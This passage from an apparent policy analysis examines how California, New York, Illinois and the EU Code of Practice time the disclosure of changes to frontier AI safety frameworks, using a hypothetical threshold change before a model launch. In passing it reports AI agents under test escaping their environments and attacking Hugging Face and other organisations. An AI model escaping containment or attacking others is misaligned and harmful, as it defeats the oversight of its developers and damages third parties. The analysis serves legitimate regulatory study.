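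One badly handled change could therefore produce three violations: publishing the new text late, acting against the old one and misdescribing the company's compliance. The maximum penalty would be $3 million in California and, if the second and third violations count as "subsequent" ones within a single case, $7 million each in New York and Illinois. The total of $17 million is less than 3.4% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

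No attorney general appears to have sought a penalty under the 30-day clause. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. In California, the closest public dispute is still the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The watchdog that made the claim cannot sue for penalties itself.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a different matter. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute on its first page, but not SB 53. Some of the allegations still resemble a claim under SB 53,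 including that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards.

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, but the state may be able to prove many more violations of the Unfair Competition Law. It also seeks restitution and court orders to stop the practices, neither of which SB 53's penalty section provides. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (2026).

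The Unfair Competition Law could become a second way to enforce the 30-day clause. It prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which courts read to include breaches of other statutes. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the state could ask a court to order a company to publish an overdue framework.

Private groups might try to do the same. New York and Illinois specify that their acts give private parties no right to sue, while California's act reserves only claims for penalties to the Attorney General. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI models had acted outside human control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not money.

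A suit over after-the-fact disclosure alone would probably fail. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that the legislature has permitted. A company that acted on a change immediately and published it on day 29 would cite the 30-day clause as that permission.

Proving that a company missed the deadline would also require proving when it made the change, and the company usually holds that evidence. The state can demand it by subpoena. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September and said the office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws. According to the November complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas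 with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a company responded that way to a question about its framework, the state might be unable to show that the 30 days had passed.

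## Notifying the AI Office under the EU Code

Measure 1.4 of the EU Code requires signatories to give the AI Office unredacted access to a framework update within five business days of confirming it. This is much less time than the state laws give developers. The Code's duty to inform the public is much weaker.

### From assessment to confirmation

Many updates begin with the yearly review, which the Code calls a framework assessment. Under Measure 1.3, the 12 months run from when a signatory places "the model" on the market, but the measure does not specify which launch starts the period for a company with several models. The company must do the assessment sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its framework has been or will be materially undermined.

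The European Commission's examples of grounds for an early reassessment include a planned change in how the company develops its models and a safeguard that has become less effective. Serious incidents and near misses can also count, including those involving another company's similar model. When agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, other signatories with comparable models may therefore have had to reassess their frameworks without waiting for the anniversary.

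An assessment covers the framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it. For adequacy, the company considers whether the framework suits the risks of its models as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. For adherence, it must list every departure from the framework since the last assessment and give the reasons. In the running example, if staff stopped using the second outside laboratory two weeks before the board voted, the company would have to list that departure.

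The company does not have to send the assessment to the AI Office, because Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates. But it must keep track of the key decisions in its risk management and show them to the Office on request, so the Office could find out that an update followed a breach if it asked.

If an assessment shows that the framework needs changing, the company must update it "without undue delay", but the Code sets no specific number of days. If a company concluded in January that a safeguard no longer worked and approved the new text in April, the five business days would start in April. The Office could still ask why the update took three months.

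An update is confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's procedures require. One company might require an executive's signature and another a board vote. If a company requires both, the notification period starts when the second approval is given. Because the framework must describe this process, the Office can check the confirmation date a company claims against the company's rules.

This is clearer than the state laws, under which a reader has to infer what it means to "make" a modification. It also gives companies some control over when the notification period starts. Suppose that under a company's framework, the chief executive can adopt changes for immediate use and the board confirms them at its next quarterly meeting. Staff could work under a change for almost three months before the notification period started, and the company would say that it had followed its procedure.

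The AI Office could reasonably answer that if staff can act on the chief executive's decision, that decision is the approval the procedure really requires, and the board's vote only ratifies it. If the board's vote is instead the required approval, a company that acts on the new text before the vote is departing from its confirmed framework, and Measure 1.2 requires signatories to implement the measures in their framework.

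### Counting five business days

In the example, the board approves the change to one laboratory on Tuesday 2 March 2027. If the day of approval does not count, the company must give the AI Office access by Tuesday 9 March. The Code does not define "business days" or say how to count them. The EU's general regulation on time limits (1182/71) excludes the day of the event and treats weekends and public holidays as non-working days. But that regulation applies to acts of the Council and the Commission, and the Code is a voluntary tool drafted by independent experts, so the regulation is more a sensible default than a binding rule.

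If staff start using the new text on 3 March, the Office may not see it until six days later. With an effective date of 1 April, the same deadline would give the Office at least 23 days' notice. Under the Code, the company chooses the effective date, so the Office receives prior notice only if the company delays the change or notifies the Office earlier than required.

The Office does not approve or reject frameworks, and the Code imposes no waiting period, so a company can apply a change as soon as it has given the Office access. The Code also does not treat silence as consent, so a company that hears nothing has no assurance that the Office is satisfied.

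Some companies may hesitate to show the Office a plan they might later drop. Under one of the Code's recitals, however, the Office will understand information about future business activities as "subject to change". The same recital applies the AI Act's confidentiality rules to what signatories send. A company could therefore share an unconfirmed draft without committing to adopt it, though no measure requires it to do so.

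### What the public receives

Because notices to the Office are confidential, they do not inform anyone else. Measure 10.2 separately requires signatories to publish a summary of their framework, and of updates to it, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The measure sets no deadline for publication.

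The company makes the first judgement about what it is necessary to publish. A good test is whether anyone outside the company and the AI Office could use the information to assess or reduce a risk. The company might argue instead that the public needs nothing because the Office has the full text and can assess the risk itself. But the Office always has the full text, so by that reasoning the measure would never require publication.

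On that test, the change from two laboratories to one probably belongs in the summary. A business that builds a product on the company's models might do more of its own testing in response, and independent researchers might look more closely at the risks the second laboratory used to examine. A change in which internal committee receives a monthly report probably doesn't belong there. The test resembles materiality under the state laws, except that a signatory can take as long as it can justify.

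A company does not have to publish a framework summary if all its models count as "similarly safe or safer". A model qualifies if it compares well with a "safe reference model" on each systemic risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference model. The Code assumes it does for its own models and for any others whose parameters and other necessary details it can obtain.

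To pass the comparison, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that add no material risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause the harm, and know of no difference in abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

A company at the frontier will rarely meet these conditions, because its newest model is usually more capable than any it has assessed before, and one such model is enough to lose the exemption. The exemption mainly helps companies behind the frontier. It covers only the duty to publish a summary. Measure 1.4 contains no similar exemption, so the AI Office still receives every update.

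The gap in Measure 10.2 matters less for a signatory that is also a large frontier developer in California, because SB 53 requires it to publish any material modification of its Californian framework within 30 days. A European developer below the state laws' revenue threshold may have to publish only what the Code requires.

### The two-week rule before a launch

The last sentence of Measure 1.1 is the closest the Code comes to requiring prior notice. A signatory must confirm "the Framework" within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, and no later than two weeks before the model's launch. The four-week deadline falls first unless the company launches the model less than six weeks after notifying the Commission. Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of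 learning that it will.

Measures 1.1 and 1.4 of the Code together imply that the AI Office should have the framework before a launch, though the Code does not state this as a requirement. If a company plans to launch on Tuesday 16 March 2027, it must confirm its framework by 2 March and give the Office access by 9 March, so the Office should have it for a week before the launch.

Public holidays can shorten the week between the notification deadline and the launch. For a launch on Thursday 8 April 2027, the last day to confirm the framework is 25 March. If Good Friday and Easter Monday both count as holidays, the five business days to notify the AI Office end on Monday 5 April, three days before the launch.

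This is clear for a company's first framework, but the leading developers already have frameworks, so the sentence provides little notice unless it also covers updates. Suppose the board confirms the change to one laboratory on 9 March, a week before the launch. If the two-week rule covers updates, the company must postpone the launch to 23 March. Otherwise it can launch on 16 March, which is also the last day for giving the Office access to the new text.

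The European Commission appears to have published no interpretation of this sentence, but its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is an example of how to interpret the Code. It analyses Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also applies the general principles of EU law of proportionality and *effet utile* (that a provision should have practical effect).

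The ordinary meaning favours the company. The sentence is in a measure headed "Creating the Framework" and mentions only "the Framework". Measures 1.4 and 10.2 add "updates thereof", and the definition of "confirmed" mentions updates, so the drafters knew how to include them. Commitment 1 separates creating a framework from updating it, and Measure 1.3, on updating, doesn't require a company to finish an update by a set date before a launch. On this reading, a company that confirmed a framework in 2025 has already met the two-week rule for all its later models.

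The AI Office could reply that, read in context, both deadlines in the sentence appear to apply to each model. The Code defines a "model" as any general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and a company makes new notifications under Article 52(1) as it develops new ones. It would be odd if a single confirmation years earlier met both deadlines for every later model. The framework that matters for a launch is the one the company will use to decide whether that model's risks are acceptable, and in the example the company confirmed that text only a week before.

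The rule's purpose also suggests that it covers updates. The two weeks presumably exist so that a company settles its safety rules before the pressure of a launch. If updates fell outside the rule, a company could confirm a strict framework in January and loosen it the day before releasing a model in March. The Code's recital on interpretation favours readings that serve the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk.

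One argument against the Office's reading is that it would be disproportionate, because even a corrected typo counts as an update under the changelog duty. If every update restarted the two-week period, fixing a spelling mistake on Monday would delay a launch planned for Wednesday by nearly two weeks. The rule might also discourage companies from improving their frameworks shortly before a launch, although a company could apply an extra safeguard immediately and add it to the framework later.

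A narrower version of the Office's argument avoids these results. The company could update its framework at any time, but would have to decide on each launch under a text it had confirmed at least two weeks earlier. Correcting the typo would not delay anything. In the example, both laboratories would still have to examine the model launching on 16 March, but one would be enough for a model launching on or after 23 March.

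The Code does not state this rule explicitly, and the company's reading is still more likely to be correct given the ordinary meaning of the text. A cautious signatory should follow the limited version anyway, because it only requires keeping an old safeguard for at most two more weeks.

Even if the Office's broadest reading is right, the two-week rule can only delay a launch. A company could still apply its revised framework from the day of confirmation to models already on the market or used only in-house. The Office would learn of the change before the launch, but possibly after the change had taken effect.

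### What a signature commits a company to

The Code's deadlines are not legal duties in the way SB 53's are. The European Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" and serves as guidance on meeting those in the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It does not mention a framework or a deadline for disclosing changes to one.

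A fine solely for missing the five-day deadline would therefore be hard to justify. But signatories rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, and a missed deadline weakens that evidence. Article 101 of the Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine on other grounds.

The five-day deadline doesn't apply to companies that don't sign the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they must report the measures they have implemented to the AI Office and show how those measures meet the Act's requirements. It suggests, for example, a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with the Code's. The Office may also send non-signatories more requests for information and for access to their models, because it knows less about how they work. But the FAQ gives no deadline for reporting a change in those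 measures, so the Office might learn of a change only by asking.

A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, and could in theory do so to avoid giving the Office access to an unwelcome change. Withdrawing would probably defeat that purpose, because it would attract attention and the company would then have to prove its compliance some other way.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the framework rules. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

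The list alone doesn't show which companies must give the Office access to their framework updates, because it includes many smaller companies and the chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to the FAQ, other providers may voluntarily sign the chapter for models of their choice.

### The Commission's powers and their use so far

For the first year, the AI Office helped signatories implement the Code and promised not to treat incomplete implementation as a breach. That period ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request documents, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

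*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights and source code when evaluating the model. The Commission may also ask for every level of access the company gives its own employees, and for more if the evaluation requires it. Before fining a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

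When a company changes its framework shortly before a launch, the Commission's most relevant power is to order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this before opening formal proceedings, but it needs an urgent reason, such as a risk of serious damage to health or safety, and a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the company has infringed the AI Act.

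If the AI Office reads on 9 March that the company now uses one laboratory, and the launch is on 16 March, the Office could ask for an explanation immediately. To block the launch, the Commission would have to find within a week that using one laboratory probably infringes Article 55 and that the danger is urgent. Deleting every safeguard against biological weapons might support such a finding, but dropping one of two outside examinations seldom would by itself, because the Code's rule on external testing sets no minimum number of laboratories.

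The Office also needs enough staff to read notifications promptly, or a week's notice will be of little use. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

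An employee who knew that staff were already following an unconfirmed text could alert the Office sooner. When enforcement began, the Office launched a secure tool for people working with model providers to report possible violations of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The employee's report would have to connect the staff's conduct to a duty in the Act.

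The framework rules appear not to have changed since July 2025. The Commission reviews the Code at least every two years, and a revised version would bind only companies that signed it. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but rolled back nothing already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The signatories' taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, works on applying the Code coherently and would be an obvious place to settle whether the two-week rule covers updates.

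The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office can use such a request to obtain information that Measure 1.4 does not cover, such as the framework assessment behind an update. A company can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading information in response, even if its framework is in order.

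In October, the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as the first test of the AI Act's rules for such models. By 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. None of the published accounts mentions a late framework notification.

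The investigations could still affect framework changes, because the AI Act exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the two companies' tests at all. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, Stanciuc wrote. Under the Code, a framework has to take account of models that are still in development or used only in-house. A signatory that loosened its rules for internal testing would have to give the Office access to the new text within five business days even if the research exemption covers that work, but the Commission might then have no power to fine it for what it did under the new rules.

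## What can happen between a change and its disclosure

These deadlines allow a company to loosen its safety rules, release a model under the looser rules and tell the public three weeks later.

### A looser threshold in March 2027

Suppose a company has signed the EU Code and also counts as a large frontier developer in California and New York. Under its framework, a model that scores above 60 on the company's test of biological-weapons knowledge may go only to customers the company has vetted. Its newest model scores 68. On Monday 1 March 2027, the company approves a revised framework that raises the threshold to 75, effective that day. On Wednesday 10 March, it releases the model to anyone with an account.

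The change is material on any likely test. The company must give the AI Office access to the new text by Monday 8 March and publish it for California and New York by Wednesday 31 March, 21 days after the launch. Because 31 March is a state holiday in California, the deadline there may move to 1 April. The example assumes that the Code's two-week rule does not cover updates, which is the more likely reading. It leaves out Illinois, where the framework duty starts in 2028.

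The table shows what each party knows if the company uses all the time it has.

| Date in 2027 | What the company does | What the AI Office knows | What the public and the state authorities know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Raises the threshold to 75 and starts using it | Nothing new | The website still gives a threshold of 60 |
| 8 March | Gives the AI Office the new text | The new threshold and the company's reasons for it | The website still gives 60 |
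| 10 March | Releases the model with a transparency report | Why the company considers the model's risks acceptable | A summary of the tests, which may not mention the threshold |
| 31 March | Publishes the new framework with a justification | Nothing new | The new threshold and the company's reasons for it |

The AI Office has two days before the launch to read the confidential text and ask questions.

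Employees know about the change from the first day, but SB 53 gives them limited protection if they report it. The act protects certain employees who go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, but not those who go to a journalist. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Using an unpublished threshold during the 30 days probably doesn't break the act, so an employee would have to rely on the second ground. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out.

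### What the launch documents reveal

A company must produce other documents around a launch that may reveal the change earlier. In the three states, the main one is the transparency report. Much of it is routine information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments under the framework, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. The developer may include all of this in a longer document, such as a system card (the technical report that companies often publish with a model).

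The California Legislature did not require the report to identify the version of the framework the company used or to give its thresholds. What readers can learn from the report therefore depends on its wording. If the company writes that the model scored 68 against a threshold of 75, anyone who checks the website will find a threshold of 60 and see that something has changed. If the company gives only the score, a careful reader may conclude that the company has broken its own rule. If it writes only that the model "did not reach the threshold for restricted access", readers will assume the score was below 60.

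That last wording could violate the ban on misleading statements. The safest course is to publish the new framework with the report on launch day, so the ban gives the company a reason to disclose early. But the company could also avoid the problem by leaving thresholds out of the report.

One reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language summary of the act, argued that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another replied that companies cannot avoid it, because they must publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments. Both points apply here, since the company has to summarise its test of biological-weapons knowledge but can keep the summary short.

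The Illinois General Assembly added a requirement that the summaries be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare results across models, but only for readers who know which threshold the company applied.

A transparency report is due only for a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, so the company would probably not owe one if it applied the new threshold only to a model it had already released. Suppose an older model scored 65, and on 1 March the company opens it to customers it has not vetted. This gives more customers access but does not alter the model.

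The EU Code requires more detail, but only the AI Office receives it. A signatory must give the Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin the company used, and give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed. The company could hardly justify releasing a model that scored 68 without referring to the threshold of 75.

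Measure 7.7 lets a signatory submit the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The signatory must still send an interim report without delay, with the justification and any information about material changes to the wider risk landscape. In the example, the full report could arrive as late as Friday 2 April, if Good Friday and Easter Monday don't count as business days. The Office might have to wait until then for the complete test results and the sample inputs and outputs that must accompany them.

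The Code is stricter about changes to a model already on the market. Suppose the company wants to remove a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, and it relied on that filter to justify the model's risks. The Code treats versions with different safeguards as different versions of a model, so removing the filter is probably a deliberate change to the model. Under Measure 7.6, the company must finish a full risk assessment and update its Model Report before customers can use the unfiltered version. It then has five business days from confirming the update to give the Office access to the report, or up to 20 if Measure 7.7 allows a delay.

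Measure 7.6 has no equivalent for changes to frameworks, such as raising a threshold from 60 to 75. The company must justify the new threshold in the framework itself, but it can start using the threshold before the Office has read the justification. Similarly, the state laws require a company to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model, but allow it to publish a modified framework after the changes take effect.

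In its Model Report, a signatory must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and any new or materially updated safeguards it plans for later versions. A report from January 2027 might therefore include a hint of a change in March. But a higher threshold is not a safeguard, so the company could argue that it had nothing to report.

### Looser rules for internal use

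A company can also apply the new threshold to models that only its staff use. Suppose that under the old text, employees needed approval for unfiltered use of any model scoring above 60. From 1 March, the company lets all its researchers use the new model without filters.

Using a model only internally requires no transparency report, because the state laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party. But a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If the company sent its last summary on 26 February, the next would be due around 26 May, almost two months after the public could read the new threshold. The summary covers only the assessments, so the company need not mention in it that it changed its framework.

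The three-month interval is only a default. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York and Illinois, the agency has to agree to a different schedule. All three states keep the summaries confidential, but in New York the office that receives them may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

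The EU Code covers internal use more directly. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and it would use the new threshold to decide. The AI Office would have the new text by 8 March. But a Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, so the Office might never receive one for a model that stays inside the company.

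### What a company may do before it publishes

The most important thing a company can do before it discloses a change is launch a model. Suppose it launches on 10 March and discloses the change on 31 March. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can still restrict access in response to objections, although people will have used the model for three weeks. If the company has let people download the weights, it cannot recall the copies, so the disclosure comes too late to affect the release.

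A company can also replace a version before anyone outside reads it. Suppose the company restores the threshold of 60 on 24 March, two weeks after the launch. It should still publish the 1 March version by 31 March, and publish the reversal with a justification by 23 April. The company might argue on 31 March that it has nothing to publish, because its framework again matches the one on its website. This argument should fail, because the duty to publish arose when the company made the modification on 1 March, and the state laws have no exception for modifications it later reverses. But if the company published neither change, outsiders would see an unchanged website and have no reason to ask about it.

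The same problem arises if the company replaces the March text with a third version and publishes only that one. Readers would then compare the third version with the first and never see the rules that applied when the model launched. The EU Code handles this better because it requires developers to send the AI Office every confirmed update with a changelog.

Finally, the company can choose when to publish within the 30 days. It could post the new framework on the evening before a holiday, or on the day it releases a popular product. It could also publish a threshold change together with other changes. The company must still justify each material change, but neither California nor New York requires it to list the changes.

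Readers may not learn exactly what changed from a justification. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks at seven companies. Eight of the revisions had an account of the changes from the company itself, and these eight contained 392 material changes. It found that for 252 of those changes (64%), someone who read only the company's account would not have learned which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 118 of the 252 (30% of all 392), the account did not even mention the type of commitment involved.

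The accounts omitted or only vaguely described 70% of the changes that weakened commitments and 52% of those that strengthened them. The gap almost disappears when Zhu counts only complete omissions, so companies seem to describe weakening changes more vaguely rather than omit them more often. These figures should be read with some caution because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked Zhu's judgements. The study also covers mainly voluntary policies, not the separate documents that some companies use to comply with SB 53.

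Zhu concludes that the 30-day rule requires the wrong document. A justification explains why a framework changed, but outsiders also need a list of the changes to each commitment. The same criticism would apply to a rule requiring advance disclosure. If the company published a vague account on 1 March, readers could spend much of the notice period working out what it meant.

### The same launch with 30 days' notice

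Now suppose the law required a company to publish any material change at least 30 days before acting on it. The company approves and publishes the new threshold on 1 March, and the change can take effect on 31 March. On 10 March the old threshold still applies, so for the next 21 days the company can release the model only to customers it has vetted.

To release the model to everyone on 10 March, the company would have had to publish the new threshold by 8 February. It might not have known the model's score by then. In that case, it would have had to choose 75 because it thought that was the right threshold, without knowing that 75 would let this model through.

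The public would know about the new threshold before the launch. A biosecurity researcher could examine the company's reasons for the change, and a business customer could decide whether it wanted a model released under the new threshold. The transparency report would also be easier to understand, because the website would show both the current threshold and the planned one.

The rule would not prevent every surprise, because the company could still change some practices or interpretations without editing the text.

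### Who has argued for and against earlier notice

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security requirement in its voluntary policy. Its security for models at a level called ASL-3 no longer had to withstand theft by employees with access to systems that process model weights. About a week later, the company announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections.

Greenblatt (2024), an AI safety researcher, criticised the timing of Anthropic's policy change in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a series of forum posts. Greenblatt argued that much of the purpose of safety policies is to let people comment in advance and press for better ones. Outsiders may not have time to understand a last-minute change and respond to it. The timing also made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic had not met its earlier standard, though Greenblatt acknowledged that it might have. Greenblatt gave the company credit for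 publishing and explaining its revisions, but objected to the lack of time for comment beforehand, which a requirement to disclose changes within 30 days would not have fixed.

In reply, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt tentatively defended late changes, arguing that a company may understand a risk better as the decision approaches and could reasonably conclude that a lower standard is enough. Under a voluntary policy, each company makes that judgement for itself. He accepted that outsiders would struggle to tell an honest judgement from a biased one. After Greenblatt replied again, Cotton-Barratt suggested that companies might specify a period for public comment before a change takes effect, and thought that even a short one could help.

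Part of Cotton-Barratt's case depended on the policies being voluntary, which is no longer true of the frameworks companies publish under SB 53. The point about learning late still holds. In the example, the company might discover in February that experts who scored 70 on its test could not complete the work in a laboratory, which would mean the test overstates what a model can do. Raising the threshold would then correct the error, and a notice rule would delay that sound decision by a month.

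That delay is a drawback, but it lets others check the claim. A company that has already seen its model's score has a commercial reason to believe that the old threshold was too strict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a revision may reflect what a company has learned about a badly calibrated commitment, but that without a changelog or a stated rationale, outsiders can't easily distinguish this from a weaker commitment. In one change it describes, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. An explanation in advance would let outsiders test the company's reasoning while the company could still change course.

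Emergencies are a better reason to allow disclosure afterwards. Suppose the company learns on 1 March that its test understates the danger and wants to lower the threshold to 45. Making it wait until 31 March would benefit nobody. Even under a rule requiring advance notice, it often wouldn't need to wait, because a framework that requires vetting above 60 does not prohibit vetting above 45. But some protocols prescribe a particular method, and a company that switched to a better one would be departing from its protocol.

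An exception for stricter rules would solve most of this problem, but someone would have to decide which changes qualify. In Zhu's study, 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments made them stricter in one respect and looser in another. A notice rule could treat these as loosening, as the study did. A company could then split the revision, applying the stricter part immediately and the looser part after 30 days.

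A rule limited to changes that loosen commitments would still cover many changes. Of the same 306 changes, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these are included as strengthening changes, the share that loosened commitments falls to just under half.

Industry groups have objected to the cost of frontier AI rules, but their best-documented complaints concern audits. According to the law firm Akerman, the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that Illinois would require audits before the state had the standards or qualified evaluators for them. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google and Amazon, said that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". Neither objection applies much to a notice rule, which needs no auditor and uses documents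 the company must publish anyway. The main burden would be the wait, which in the example means 21 days of lost sales to customers the company has not vetted, and perhaps a competitor launching first.

Anthropic praised SB 53 for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". A notice rule would still let a company adopt any framework text it wanted, but would give it less flexibility over timing.

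Companies might also say less in their frameworks if changes took longer. A company that has to wait 30 days to move a threshold from 60 to 75 has a reason to write "a high score" instead. This is probably the most serious long-term drawback of a notice rule, because a vague framework is harder to enforce and needs fewer revisions. However, companies already remove numbers without such a rule. Zhu found that Google DeepMind had dropped the example "2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research. xAI replaced a numerical limit on its models' dishonesty rate with a general statement about acceptable risk. Without some requirement for detail, a notice rule could speed up this trend.

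Security is a weaker objection to advance notice. If a company announces that it will relax a safeguard on 31 March, attackers learn when to try, but they would also learn from a later disclosure that the safeguard is already weaker. The company can redact sensitive passages in either case. Advance notice adds danger mainly when a company is fixing a weakness, because attackers could learn of the weakness before it is fixed. An exception for changes that make a company's rules stricter would cover that situation too.

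Some commentators care more about whether a company will keep its commitments than about how quickly it can drop them. In 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. This view is compatible with prior notice, since a company can honestly announce that it will drop a commitment in 30 days.

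The same authors worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Advance notice could make this worse by letting competitors prepare to match a looser threshold before it takes effect. It would also give critics time to object before that threshold becomes normal practice.

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), a paper on a different kind of disclosure, argues that governments may have to catch up, and may overreact, if they first learn about a powerful model from a company's announcement. With earlier information, they can prepare cybersecurity and police responses, and outside testers can plan their work. This argument applies only partly to frameworks, because a government that knows a threshold will rise still doesn't know when a dangerous model will exist. But if the company had given notice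 of the change on 1 March, outside testers could have arranged to examine the model as soon as it came out.

### What notice can achieve without a veto

None of the four sets of rules lets an authority approve or reject a framework change. If California required 30 days' notice of a change, a company could publish a new threshold on 1 March, receive hundreds of objections and start using it on 31 March anyway. American federal agencies that invite comments on a proposed rule must consider the significant ones and explain their decision, and courts can set the rule aside if an agency doesn't. A company would have no such duty unless the law created one.

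Akerman compares the Illinois act to securities law, in which the state requires disclosure and leaves the judgement to the public. But notice would protect the public less than disclosure protects investors, who can sell their shares if they dislike what a company discloses. Someone who thinks the new threshold makes a biological attack more likely cannot avoid the risk by refusing to use the model.

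Notice would therefore work mainly through people the company needs, such as its employees, large customers and outside testers. Before a launch, they can refuse to sign off, delay a contract or ask for another test. Legislators and regulators could also ask questions, although a state attorney general would have no violation to pursue if the company followed the rule. A company that had already decided to accept the criticism could ignore all of these people.

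The European Commission is the exception, because in urgent cases it can order interim measures against a model. In the example, the AI Office receives the new threshold two days before the launch, which is too late for the Commission to prepare such an order unless the case is very clear. Under a 30-day rule, the Commission would have had a month.

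## Checking from outside when a framework changed

To check whether a company met a deadline or gave any warning, an outsider has to work out the dates from public evidence. That evidence usually shows when a text appeared, but rarely when the company approved it or when staff started following it.

### Five steps

1. Find the version history. Some companies keep old versions on a policy page or print a changelog in the document. Otherwise, look in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages.
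2. Compare the texts. A company may publish a redline (a copy with the insertions and deletions marked), but it is worth running a separate comparison, because companies' summaries leave things out.
3. Separate the effective date printed on the document from the date the text first appeared online.
4. Look for a justification in the changelog, on the policy page and in the company's other safety reports.
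5. Match the dates to model releases, and check whether the changed rule applied to the model in question.

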